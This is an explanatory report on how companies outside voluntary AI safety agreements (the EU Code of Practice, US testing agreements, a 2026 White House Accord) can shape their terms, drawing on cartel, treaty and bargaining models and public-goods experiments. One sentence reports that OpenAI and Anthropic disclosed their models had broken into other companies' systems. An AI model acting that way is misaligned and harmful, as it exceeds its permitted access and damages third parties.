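# How firms that do not sign voluntary AI safety agreements can influence their terms

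## What voluntary AI safety agreements are and who stands outside them

A voluntary AI safety agreement is a set of promises that companies developing advanced AI make about how they will test, secure and report on their models. A government or international body, called the convener, usually brings the companies together and hosts the agreement. No law requires a company to join, and in most cases no court can enforce its promises. The promises mostly concern frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, which only a few companies have the money and computing power to train.

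Governments have organized several of these agreements since 2023, and their lists of signatories differ. Some developers refused to sign, one signed a single chapter of a longer text, and many were never invited. These companies still have a stake in the terms, because terms that most of the industry accepts can become what customers expect or what legislators copy. An agreement also covers less of the risk when a large developer stays out, so the two sides have something to bargain over, at least in principle. That alone does not show that outside companies have changed the terms.

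### Why companies sign and why they stay out

The best-documented incentive to sign is lighter supervision. The European Union's AI Act already binds developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies get by proving compliance in other ways.

Access to officials also matters, but it is harder to attribute to signing an agreement. According to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went to the White House in late July 2026 to discuss the government's planned model tests, the week before officials presented them to the industry. OpenAI already had a testing agreement with the government, but nothing shows that the agreement got him the meeting.

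Companies also sign for their reputation, and perhaps to prevent legislation. No company announces the second motive, so the evidence for it is circumstantial. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, contains the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Codification, the step from voluntary terms to law or regulation, was already a real possibility. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points to a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, with many of the same principles. A company that expects a law can sign in the hope of making it unnecessary, or of having legislators copy a text it finds tolerable.

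Some companies sign more because of pressure than because of incentives. In June 2026 the Trump administration emailed Meta to press it to submit its models for review, according to a New York Times report relayed in The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*. Earlier that month, the administration had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. A company considering whether to refuse a voluntary request from the administration would presumably have had that order in mind.

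One reason to stay out is the burden of taking part. Under a review framework that White House officials presented to companies in August 2026, a developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds that the developer's own employees would reportedly have limited access to the model meanwhile. Another reason is legal risk. The Accord's signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A company may also disagree with the terms, or may never have been asked to sign.

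A company's outside option is what it gets if it stays out of an agreement. The better that option, the more the company can demand for joining. A developer that declines the EU Code must still comply with the AI Act, so its outside option is the same legal duty with more paperwork. A company that stays out of the Accord faces no such duty and loses goodwill at most.

### Five arrangements

The first of these agreements was the White House commitments of July 2023, which the Biden administration negotiated with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for security risks before release. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists eight more companies that made similar promises that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability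 AI.

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies initially signed, including Zhipu AI of China and Mistral AI of France. Each promised to publish a framework defining the level of risk it would treat as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that level.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it in a process open to many interested parties. Its three chapters are Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security, and the last is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories, many of them small European firms, plus xAI, which had signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

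The US government tests AI models under separate agreements between each developer and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements by August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

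President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page Accord commits the companies to four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. It has no penalties and no timeline. Four weeks later, Crowell & Moring still counted only six companies that had signed.

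The table shows where ten developers and suppliers stand. "Not a signatory" means only that the company's name is absent.

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | US testing agreements | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed (2024) | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed (2024) | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed (2026) | Signed |
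| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed (2026) | Attended, did not sign |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed | None announced | Attended, did not sign |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused | None by 23 June 2026; "hope to sign" | Signed |
| xAI | Not a signatory | Signed | Safety and Security chapter only | Signed (2026) | Signed |
| Nvidia | Signed (September) | Joined later | Not a signatory | None announced | Signed |
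| Mistral AI | Not a signatory | Signed | Signed | None announced | Not a signatory |
| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | Not a signatory | Not a signatory | None announced | Not a signatory |

Meta's row is the most uneven. The company signed in 2023 and 2024, then publicly refused to sign the EU Code in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty. In June 2026, according to the New York Times, it was the only major US developer without a testing agreement. Three months later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed the Accord. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports by Semafor and Politico that he had also circulated the draft. "Non-signatory" therefore describes a company's position on one agreement at one time. This makes influence harder to attribute, because a company can use the standing it gained within one agreement in a dispute over another.

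### Four ways of being outside

A signatory is a company that has publicly put its name to an agreement. A non-signatory is any relevant company that has not, and the term covers several quite different situations.

Refusers are firms that were invited to sign an agreement and publicly declined. Meta, which refused to sign the EU Code, is a useful case because it stated its objections, and anyone can compare them with what happened to the Code afterwards.

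A partial signatory accepts some chapters of an agreement and rejects others. xAI, as a partial signatory, must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Firms can partially sign an agreement only if it has separable parts, so they cannot partially sign the single-page Accord.

Many companies were never asked to join. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials presented the August 2026 review framework. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them, and even companies that work with such models were unsure whether they could submit one. People in the industry disagree about whether exclusion hurts these companies. It could help those trying to catch up, because they would face fewer regulatory hurdles than the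 leaders, or it could push customers towards closed models that have the government's approval. If the second effect is larger, the excluded companies have a poor alternative to joining and no invitation whose terms they could negotiate.

Other companies' reasons for not signing are not publicly known. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su and two Palantir executives among those who attended the White House meeting without signing, but gives no reason for any of them. Some may have had reasons other than protest, since AMD mainly makes chips and Bezos no longer runs Amazon day to day. Not signing is therefore weak evidence that a company disagreed with the accord, and no evidence that it demanded anything.

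In June 2026, Meta had not signed the testing agreements but was still negotiating, so it fit none of these descriptions well. It told Reuters that it was "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon. A company in that position may have more say over the details than one that has left the talks, but the bargaining happens in private.

### Three levels at which terms can change

The terms of an agreement are what its signatories have agreed to do. They exist at three levels: the text, the official guidance, definitions and standards that settle what the text means in practice, and how strictly anyone applies it.

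The distinction matters because a company that fails to change the text can still get what it wants through the standards and definitions used to apply it. The Accord leaves many of these open. Its signatories promise to use an independent external auditor or evaluator, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text establishes no common auditor and no single testing method. The participating companies are to work out standards at their regular meetings, so much of the interpretation will fall to signatories, and a company that does not join gives up its seat at those meetings. The August 2026 framework leaves even more undefined. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but Nolan's source said that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Whoever defines those terms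 will decide which companies the framework covers.

### Routes of influence

A company outside an agreement could plausibly affect its terms in six ways.

1. It can apply public pressure, criticising the terms openly so that the convener softens them to avoid the embarrassment of a prominent absence.
2. It can use competitive signalling, which means releasing capable models with weaker safeguards, or letting it be known that it will, and so raising the price signatories pay for caution. This route works most directly where a signatory's safety policy has a competitor clause, a provision that lets the developer relax its safeguards if a rival offers similar capability with weaker ones. A related argument appeals to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available from other models.
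3. It can negotiate over revisions, offering to join if the text changes. How far this gets depends partly on whether the agreement has an accession procedure (a written rule for how a new party joins) or an amendment procedure (a written rule for how the text is changed and who has a say).
4. It can take part in drafting and then decline to sign, leaving its mark on a text that does not bind it.
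5. It can write a rival code, a set of commitments that companies outside the agreement draw up for themselves, and invite the convener or the public to treat it as equivalent.
6. It can lobby the convener privately. Signatories do this as well, which makes an outsider's share of the result hard to isolate.

### A test of influence

A change that suits a non-signatory does not by itself show that the non-signatory caused it. It helps to ask whether the company stated a demand, whether the terms then moved towards that demand at any of the three levels, whether signatories wanted the same change, and what else could explain the change.

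A small episode shows how to apply the questions, though the company involved was an insider. On 3 August 2026 OpenAI said that it had asked the administration to put the Commerce Department's AI safety specialists at the centre of any cybersecurity testing. This was a clear, dated demand. Three days later Nolan reported that an assortment of officials, rather than a single agency, would run the reviews. OpenAI therefore seems to have failed on the second question, although the Commerce specialists may still have a large role.

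The fourth question will often be the hardest. CAISI renegotiated its earlier testing agreements before May 2026, and NIST attributes the changes to directives from the commerce secretary and to the administration's AI Action Plan. Even if an outside company had asked for exactly those changes, the new terms would have owed more to a change of government than to the request. Accidents can also lead to new terms. By early August 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, and those incidents alone could explain stricter terms adopted after that date.

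The test also misses some real influence. A convener that expects a large developer to refuse may weaken a draft before anyone objects, leaving no stated demand to find. The test also misses private lobbying unless someone leaks it. Finding no stated demand is therefore weaker evidence against influence than finding that a company made a public demand and the terms did not change.

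## What bargaining and coalition models predict

Economists and political scientists have long studied what an outsider can extract from a group that wants it to join. They built their models for cartels, pollution agreements and monetary unions, not for AI companies, but the models tie an outsider's influence to conditions that one can look for in the AI cases. In one model, the most reluctant party more or less sets the terms, while in another, the insiders go ahead without the outsider and leave it worse off than before the agreement.

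### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the basic vocabulary in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which asks how a declining organization learns that something is wrong. Its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Easy exit tends to weaken voice, since people who can simply leave have little reason to argue. But managers listen most to complaints from people who could leave and have not yet done so.

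In Hirschman's account, a company that is still negotiating, as Meta was over US testing in June 2026, has more influence than one that has left the negotiations. The account applies less well to a company that never joined. Hirschman's managers care about exit because they lose revenue or members, and a company that never signed causes neither loss by refusing.

Hirschman also saw that some exits are incomplete. Parents who move their children to a private school still live among people educated in public schools. Similarly, an AI developer can decline to sign an agreement, but if legislators later copy it into law, the developer cannot easily escape that law. It therefore has a reason to keep arguing about the agreement's terms after rejecting them. Estimating how much its absence hurts the group, however, requires a model of the group.

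### When a group of signatories holds together

*On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models a market of identical firms, some of which form a cartel and hold back production to keep the price high. The other firms sell at the same price but produce as much as is profitable, so they earn more than the members do. The economist George Stigler had noticed the same difficulty with mergers in 1950. In a passage the paper quotes, he wrote that a merger's promoter can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

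It would seem to follow that no cartel can last. But a member that leaves also pushes the price down, because the cartel it leaves behind is smaller. It has to compare its present profit with what it would earn outside at the new, lower price. Write in(k) for the profit of each member of a cartel of k firms, and out(k) for the profit of each firm outside it. The cartel is stable when two conditions hold:

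- out(k − 1) ≤ in(k), so no member gains by leaving;
- in(k + 1) ≤ out(k), so no outsider gains by joining.

With a finite number of firms, a stable cartel always exists. The proof starts from a cartel of one and adds firms as long as an outsider would gain by joining. This ends, at the latest, when every firm has joined. If the industry consists of infinitely many tiny firms, one firm's departure doesn't move the price, so every member does better by leaving and no cartel is stable. In one example with simple demand and cost curves, the only stable cartel has three members, whether the industry has 4 firms or 400.

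d'Aspremont and colleagues conclude that stability depends on how much one firm's arrival or departure changes prices and profits. Only a few companies train frontier AI models, so one company's decision could plausibly change what signing is worth to the others. The model has an obvious gap for the present question, however, because its outsiders never bargain. The cartel picks the price that suits it, the other firms take that price as given, and a refusal matters only through its effect on supply.

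The economist Scott Barrett applied the same two conditions to environmental treaties in the early 1990s. In a worked version published by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, N identical countries each choose how much pollution to cut. Each country benefits from the total cut, Q, but bears only the cost of its own cut, q, so its net benefit is wQ − cq²/2. A country acting alone cuts w/c. If k countries sign a treaty and maximize their joint benefit, each cuts k times as much, because it now also counts the benefit to the other k − 1 signatories. The results below are for ten countries, with w = 10 and c = 0.25.

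| Signatories | Cut by each signatory | Net benefit to a signatory | Net benefit to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – |

A treaty of three countries is stable. A member that left would get 4,600 outside a treaty of two, the same as it gets now. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining, less than the 6,200 it gets by staying out. The treaty raises the ten countries' total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would raise it to 200,000.

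In this model, a country's absence weakens the terms even if no one demands it. When one of three signatories leaves, each of the other two lowers its cut from 120 to 80. But the country that left would prefer that they kept cutting 120, because an outsider benefits more when the signatories cut more. Firms outside a cartel likewise prefer it to keep prices high. An AI developer that was sure it would never be bound should therefore be content to see its competitors accept strict terms, which slow them down without restricting it. A developer that publicly demands looser terms presumably expects the terms to apply to it anyway, because it may sign later, they may become law, or its customers may expect it to follow them.

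The figure of three depends heavily on the formulas. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* repeats it as the maximum in the basic model, provided that emissions must stay above zero. With other formulas for benefits and costs, the FAO text reports stable treaties of every size, from no members to all of them. It also reports a result that depends less on the formulas, which is that when many countries share a problem, a treaty can achieve little more than they would have achieved separately. One of the formulas allows large treaties, but only when full cooperation would have added very little.

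### Many members or strict terms

These results suggest that a convener has to choose between many signatories and strict terms. This gives a reluctant firm influence over the terms, because the convener has to ask less of everyone to get that firm to sign. Barrett argued in later work that countries will often do better with a treaty that is "broad but shallow" than with one that is "narrow but deep". His result assumes a somewhat weaker form of rationality than the usual models do, and a treaty that is conditional on full participation. A convener that loosens its terms to bring everyone in may therefore have judged correctly that more participation justifies weaker terms, rather than given in to a refuser.

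Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments follows from assuming that all members must adopt an identical policy. If members can commit to different levels, a broad class of agreements can admit reluctant members without loosening what the others do. The Seoul commitments work a little like this, since each company sets its own limits. A reluctant company can then get easier terms for itself without affecting anyone else's. If all companies had to sign a single common text, accommodating the reluctant company would loosen the terms for everyone.

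Benefits reserved for signatories also weaken an outsider's bargaining position, because a company that values them loses more by not signing. Brau and Carraro (2011), in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, list several from the economic literature: a greener reputation that raises demand, financial or technical help from regulators, shared information, and avoidance of costlier regulation. However, companies that never signed may also avoid that regulation.

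### The toughest firm and the firm left behind

In the models covered so far, no outsider bargains. *A bargaining model of voluntary environmental agreements* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2002) has several firms in the same market negotiate with a regulator. Its main result is a "toughest firm principle", under which the firm with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control essentially determines the outcome. If the principle held for AI agreements, a convener could predict the final terms by asking the most resistant developer what it would accept, and the other developers' preferences would hardly matter.

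If an agreement requires every firm to accept the same terms, each firm has a veto, and the one that would lose least if talks failed can hold out longest. The AI agreements described earlier do not require every firm's consent. The EU Code went ahead without Meta, and the White House Accord went ahead without Microsoft and Amazon. Without a formal veto, the toughest bargainer can still weaken the terms, but only if the convener thinks an agreement without that firm is hardly worth having.

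The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued nearly the reverse in *Ruling the World* (2000), a book about why states join international institutions that they never wanted. He held that powerful states can sometimes cooperate without the rest, and that this removes the status quo, which the others liked best. Suppose an outsider values having no agreement at 5, joining one at 3, and staying outside one at 1. Once the insiders go ahead, it joins to get 3 rather than 1. It is 2 worse off than before, although nobody forced it to join. Gruber applied the argument to the European Monetary System and the North American Free Trade Agreement.

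In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of the book, Rosecrance credits Gruber with new insight into why states join institutions when balance-of-power reasoning implies they should resist. But he disagrees with Gruber's explanation of why such institutions have become stronger and more numerous.

A company that refuses an agreement and signs a year later may have won better terms, or it may have found that staying out put it at a growing disadvantage. The only way to tell which is to compare the terms it refused with the terms it signed.

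In Gruber's model, outsiders lose when others cooperate, while in the cartel and treaty models they gain. This difference explains most of the disagreement about an outsider's influence. If customers and governments favour signatories, a non-signatory is like Gruber's outsiders and has little to bargain with. If signing mainly means slower releases and more paperwork, a non-signatory can take business from the signatories. An AI agreement could hurt some non-signatories and help others. For example, staying out might badly hurt a supplier to government, while a company selling consumer products could ignore the agreement.

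Gruber later allowed that the losers might have some influence. In *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (2005), he asked why the founders of so many institutions leave the terms open to revision. The European Monetary System, for example, let its members periodically realign their exchange rates. The usual explanation is that founders can't foresee everything. Gruber suggests that they may also leave the rules loose on purpose, so that future opponents can soften or reinterpret them instead of seriously challenging the whole arrangement. On that view, a reluctant company gets its concession by joining the agreement and then influencing how its terms are interpreted.

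The White House Accord is loose in this way, but the fact that there is not yet a settled method for testing AI models seems to explain this at least as well. The drafters could hardly have specified a method even if they had wanted to.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows when each of these opposing results holds. A convener wants four firms to accept one common level of strictness. The strictest levels they will accept are 10, 8, 6 and 3. The convener tries to maximize the number of signatories multiplied by the level of strictness.

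If the convener sets strictness at 10, only one firm signs, and the score (strictness times the number of signers) is 10. At 8, two firms sign and the score is 16. At 6, three firms sign and the score is 18. The fourth firm signs only if strictness drops to 3, which lowers the score to 12. The convener therefore chooses 6 without the fourth firm, whose refusal has no effect on the terms. If the convener had needed all four firms, the fourth firm's limit would have forced it to choose 3.

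Suppose the fourth firm competes with the others. While it works under weaker safeguards, the others find it harder to be as cautious, so each lowers the maximum it will accept. Some developers have written this kind of reaction into their policies as competitor clauses. The table shows the effect of larger reductions.

| Loss that the outsider imposes | Remaining firms' maximums | Best score without the outsider | Score if the convener concedes | Convener's best choice |
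|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 8, 6 | 3 × 6 = 18 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Do without it |
| 1 | 9, 7, 5 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Do without it |
| 2 | 8, 6, 4 | 3 × 4 = 12 or 2 × 6 = 12 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Either |
| 3 | 7, 5, 3 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Concede |

With a loss of 3, the best the convener can do without the fourth firm is two signatories at a strictness of 5. The convener now does better to give the fourth firm what it wants, lowering the strictness to 3. The break-even loss is 2, above which the convener does better to concede than to go without the fourth firm.

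In the row with a loss of 1, the convener makes no concession and the outsider does not join, yet the terms drop from 6 to 5 because the signatories will no longer accept more. A non-signatory can thus loosen an agreement without asking for anything, just by competing with the signatories. Correspondence and negotiating records would not reveal this influence, because they would show only signatories asking for lighter terms.

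Conceding can also be bad for safety even when it raises the convener's score. In the last row, if the convener doesn't concede, two firms sign at a strictness of 5 and two stay outside. If the two outside would have worked at about 3 anyway, the concession gains two signatures and makes the two most careful firms less careful. Multiplying signatories by strictness doesn't capture this, because the score counts a signature whether or not it changes what the firm does.

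The example also assumes that the convener knows each firm's maximum, that competition affects all the signatories equally, and that strictness is a single number. None of these assumptions is true of a real agreement. Real agreements have many provisions, so a convener can often make a concession on one that matters to the outsider without changing the rest.

### When a law would apply anyway

Many companies sign voluntary agreements because they fear something worse, such as legislation. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator that offers a polluting firm a voluntary agreement and may obtain legislation if the firm refuses. They returned to the subject in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). With a single firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, because voluntary terms can be cheaper to meet than a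 law. How much the agreement requires of the firm depends on how likely the law is.

A firm that expects a law to cost it 100, and gives the law a 30% chance of passing, will accept voluntary terms that cost up to 30. If the chance rises to 60%, it will accept terms that cost up to 60. Segerson and Miceli find that if the law is probable enough, the agreement can reach the level that is best for society, but won't necessarily do so.

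In the worked example, suppose that a law held the fourth firm to a strictness of 6 whether or not it signed. The firm would give up nothing by signing at 6, and the other firms would no longer face a rival working at 3. The convener would get 4 × 6 = 24 if the firm signed and 3 × 6 = 18 if it did not, and would have no reason to lower the terms to 3 in either case. A company that refuses the Code is in a similar position under the EU's AI Act.

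A threat of law against the whole industry works differently. If the signatories do enough to persuade legislators to hold off, the companies that stayed out escape the law as well. Segerson and Miceli find that such free-riding can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that when an industry must meet a fixed overall target for emissions or face a tax, some firms still have an incentive to take part even though others free-ride. But each firm that stays out leaves more for the participants to do. This makes them worse off, which is what gave the outsider its leverage over the convener in the worked example. So a threatened law weakens a non-signatory's bargaining position if it would bind that company regardless of what the others do, but may strengthen it if the others' good behaviour would prevent the law.

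Companies can also make the threatened legislation less likely. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models the chance of legislation as the outcome of a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby. With the figures above, a company whose lobbying reduces the chance of a law from 60% to 30% halves what the convener can ask of every firm, and it can do so without mentioning the agreement.

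A firm can also write its own rules. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (2010) models a firm that commits to better behaviour to pre-empt public policy. This makes society better off if the regulator can only impose a mandatory rule, but worse off if the regulator would otherwise have negotiated a voluntary agreement. A firm's own code could therefore influence an official agreement by making tougher terms look unnecessary, even if the convener adopts none of it. However, the model has only one firm, and one developer's code may do little to reassure a regulator worried about several.

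### Believable refusals and eager conveners

A refusal gives a firm bargaining power only if the convener believes it. In the last row of the table, the convener scores 10 without the fourth firm, so it would accept a strictness as low as 2.5 to get all four firms to sign, since 4 × 2.5 = 10. The fourth firm would prefer 2.5 but would also sign at 3. If the convener knows this, it will offer 3 and wait. To get a lower strictness, the firm has to convince the convener that it would reject 3.

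Firms that the convener already plans to include can also bluff, within limits. With no competition from outside, the third firm could claim a maximum strictness of 5.5 instead of 6. The convener would lower the terms to keep it, because three signatories at 5.5 yield 16.5, while two at 8 yield 16. If the firm claimed a maximum of 5, three signatories would yield only 15, and the convener would do better with two at 8.

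A company's refusal to sign is most credible when others can see that it has a good outside option. A company that earns most of its money from customers who do not care about the agreement, for example, can refuse and be believed. A company can also make its refusal more credible by doing something that would be hard to reverse. An executive who publicly rejects a text and gives detailed reasons will find it embarrassing to sign the same text a month later, and the convener knows this. A company will have more trouble being believed if it needs government contracts, or if it has previously called a text unacceptable and then signed it unchanged.

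Signatories must also believe that the outsider will compete with weaker safeguards. They have a reason to exaggerate this threat, because a reckless rival gives them a respectable argument for lighter terms. When a signatory says that a competitor forced it to seek lighter terms, that may be true or it may be an excuse. Knowing whether customers were leaving would help show which.

These results assume a convener that cares equally about signatures and strictness. Governments have other aims, such as announcing a success before an election or avoiding a conspicuous absence at the signing. Suppose that the convener in the example squares the number of signatories before multiplying, so that broad participation counts for more. Three firms at 6 now score 9 × 6 = 54 and four at 3 score 16 × 3 = 48. The convener still prefers the stricter agreement without the fourth firm, but the break-even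 loss falls from 2 to two-thirds, so a much weaker competitor can win a concession. If the convener cubes the number, the scores are 162 and 192, and it concedes even to an outsider that imposes no loss.

In the literature on pollution, Hansen (1997) shows that voluntary agreements may raise firms' costs and leave society worse off, and suggests that a legislature with an effective veto reduces this danger. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, describes agreements in which the government offers only modest technical help and good publicity. Earlier work had treated these as a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation, but Lyon argues that they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a tax impossible. A firm that has not signed is then in a comfortable position, because no law backs the agreement and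 the convener may have little to show for its efforts except the list of signatories.

### A prediction that cases can test

Bargaining and coalition models predict that a non-signatory will have more influence on the terms the more its absence harms the signatories, and less when a credible law would bind it anyway. How closely the company competes with the signatories should matter more than its size or fame. A developer whose cheaper or less restricted models are taking the signatories' customers should have some influence even if nobody invited it to take part, while a large company in a neighbouring business should have little.

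Looking at timing also makes the prediction easier to check. Under the competitive route, the signatories should start asking for lighter terms after the outsider begins to hurt them, and the terms should change after that. Under the negotiating route, the convener should approach the outsider or change a provision it has objected to. It would count against the prediction if a convener loosened its terms to please a company whose absence did not hurt the signatories, unless separate evidence showed that the convener mainly wanted signatures. It would also count against the prediction if a company won looser terms by refusing to sign even though an existing law already bound it to the same duties.

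A credible prospect of legislation reduces what a company can gain by refusing to sign, but it gives the company more reason to care about the terms, because legislators may copy them. Loud objections may therefore be most common where refusal achieves least, and a company in that position would do better to help draft the agreement or lobby over how officials will interpret it. Laboratory experiments can test parts of this reasoning, but models can't settle whether signatories are worse off when a particular AI developer stays out, because that depends on markets and politics.

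## What experiments and statistical studies have measured

In bargaining models, players know what is good for them and act on it. Researchers can test this assumption by paying people to play similar games in a laboratory. They can also compare companies that joined a voluntary programme with companies that stayed out. Both methods measure who joins an agreement and how well its members keep to it, but not who changed its text. Measuring that would require comparing successive drafts with what each company asked for.

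### When one player stays out

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, recruited 164 people in Amsterdam and put them in groups of four that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, every player had 20 points to keep or put into a common fund. Each point in the fund gave each of the four players 0.4 points in one version and 0.65 in another. A player who contributed a point therefore got back less than a point, but all four did better if everyone contributed.

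In the main versions, each player first said whether they were willing to join a binding group. The willing players then voted, and the group formed only if they all agreed. Members had to contribute all 20 points and share a cost of 2 points, while outsiders could choose how much to contribute. The table, calculated from these rules, shows what each player would earn if outsiders contributed nothing.

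| Members | Member's points (return 0.4) | Outsider's points (return 0.4) | Member's points (return 0.65) | Outsider's points (return 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 | 25 | 46 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 38.3 | 59 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – | 51.5 | – |

At the lower return, three players do better by forming a group than by having no group, and the fourth earns 44 points by staying out but 31.5 by joining. If everyone cared only about points, one player would stay out and the other three would form the group.

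Binding groups formed 43% of the time at the lower return and 61% at the higher one, and most of them included all four players (83% and 68%). When exactly three players were willing to join, they usually voted against forming the group, which went ahead in 23% of those cases at the lower return and 37% at the higher, compared with 69% and 91% when all four were willing. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this largely to a sense of fairness, which makes people reluctant to bind themselves while someone else profits from it.

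However, the players gave up less for fairness than it appears from the table. When no group formed at the lower return, they still contributed 4.2 points each on average and ended up with about 22.5, so they lost less than a point by turning down a group of three. At the higher return, the same calculation shows them giving up nearly 5 points, and they still turned down most groups of three.

This gives an outsider more power than it has in the cartel and treaty models, where the insiders carry on without it. In Amsterdam, an outsider's absence usually meant there was no agreement. Failed attempts to form a group may also lower contributions. At the higher return, players contributed an average of 8.5 points in rounds without a group, compared with 12.4 in a control game where groups were impossible, though the difference was only marginally significant.

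But the terms in this experiment were fixed, so the outsider could not use its power by offering to join in exchange for easier ones. The vote also had to be unanimous, so one resentful member could block the group. The EU Code needed no comparable vote and went ahead without Meta. If signatories to an AI agreement resent a competitor that stays out, they are more likely to ask for lighter terms than to bring the whole agreement down.

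The result also depends on group size. *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (2025) reports that binding groups almost never form when there are eight or twelve players instead of four. In larger groups, fewer people are willing to bind themselves, and those who are willing struggle to reach a unanimous decision. Six companies signed the White House Accord and sixteen initially signed the Seoul commitments, so an AI convener that insisted on unanimity could easily fail to get any agreement.

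### Do weaker terms attract more members?

A convener that wants more firms to sign can ask less of them. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested this on 500 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten for ten paid rounds. The game has the same structure as Barrett's treaty model, and theory again predicts a coalition of three players. Each player could contribute from 0 to 100. A player acting alone did best by contributing 5, but the group did best if everyone contributed 50.

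| Version of the game | How the contribution was set | Average number of members | Average contribution, all ten players |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | Each player chose freely | – | 12.3 |
| Strict terms | Members had to give what was best for them jointly | 3.50 | 12.1 |
| Halved terms | Members had to give half as much | 3.22 | 8.5 |
| Members set the terms | The lowest minimum that any member proposed bound them all | 5.07 | 14.8 |
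| Compulsory membership | The lowest minimum that any player proposed bound all ten | 10 | 22.1 |

In theory, halving the terms could hold together a coalition of six, but average membership was slightly lower than under the strict terms, and contributions fell by almost a third. This suggests that conveners who weaken a draft in advance may not persuade reluctant companies to sign.

The experiment is weaker evidence about a company that refuses to sign because of a specific clause. The experimenters halved the terms for everyone, though no player had asked them to. A company that has named the clause it objects to may well sign if the convener removes it.

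Membership rose only in the version of the experiment where members set the terms themselves. Players first decided whether to join. Members then learned how many had joined, each proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became binding. On average, members contributed 83% of what would have been best for them as a group. This share fell as the coalition grew, which means larger coalitions chose weaker terms.

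It is less clear that members set low minimums to attract or keep participants. Membership for the round had closed before anyone proposed a minimum, so a low one couldn't bring in anyone until the next round. People were less likely to join after a round with strict terms, which would give members a reason to propose lower minimums if they noticed the pattern. Dannenberg and colleagues speculate about two other explanations. Members may have wanted to limit the gap between themselves and the free-riders, or larger groups may have been more likely to include someone who proposed a low minimum.

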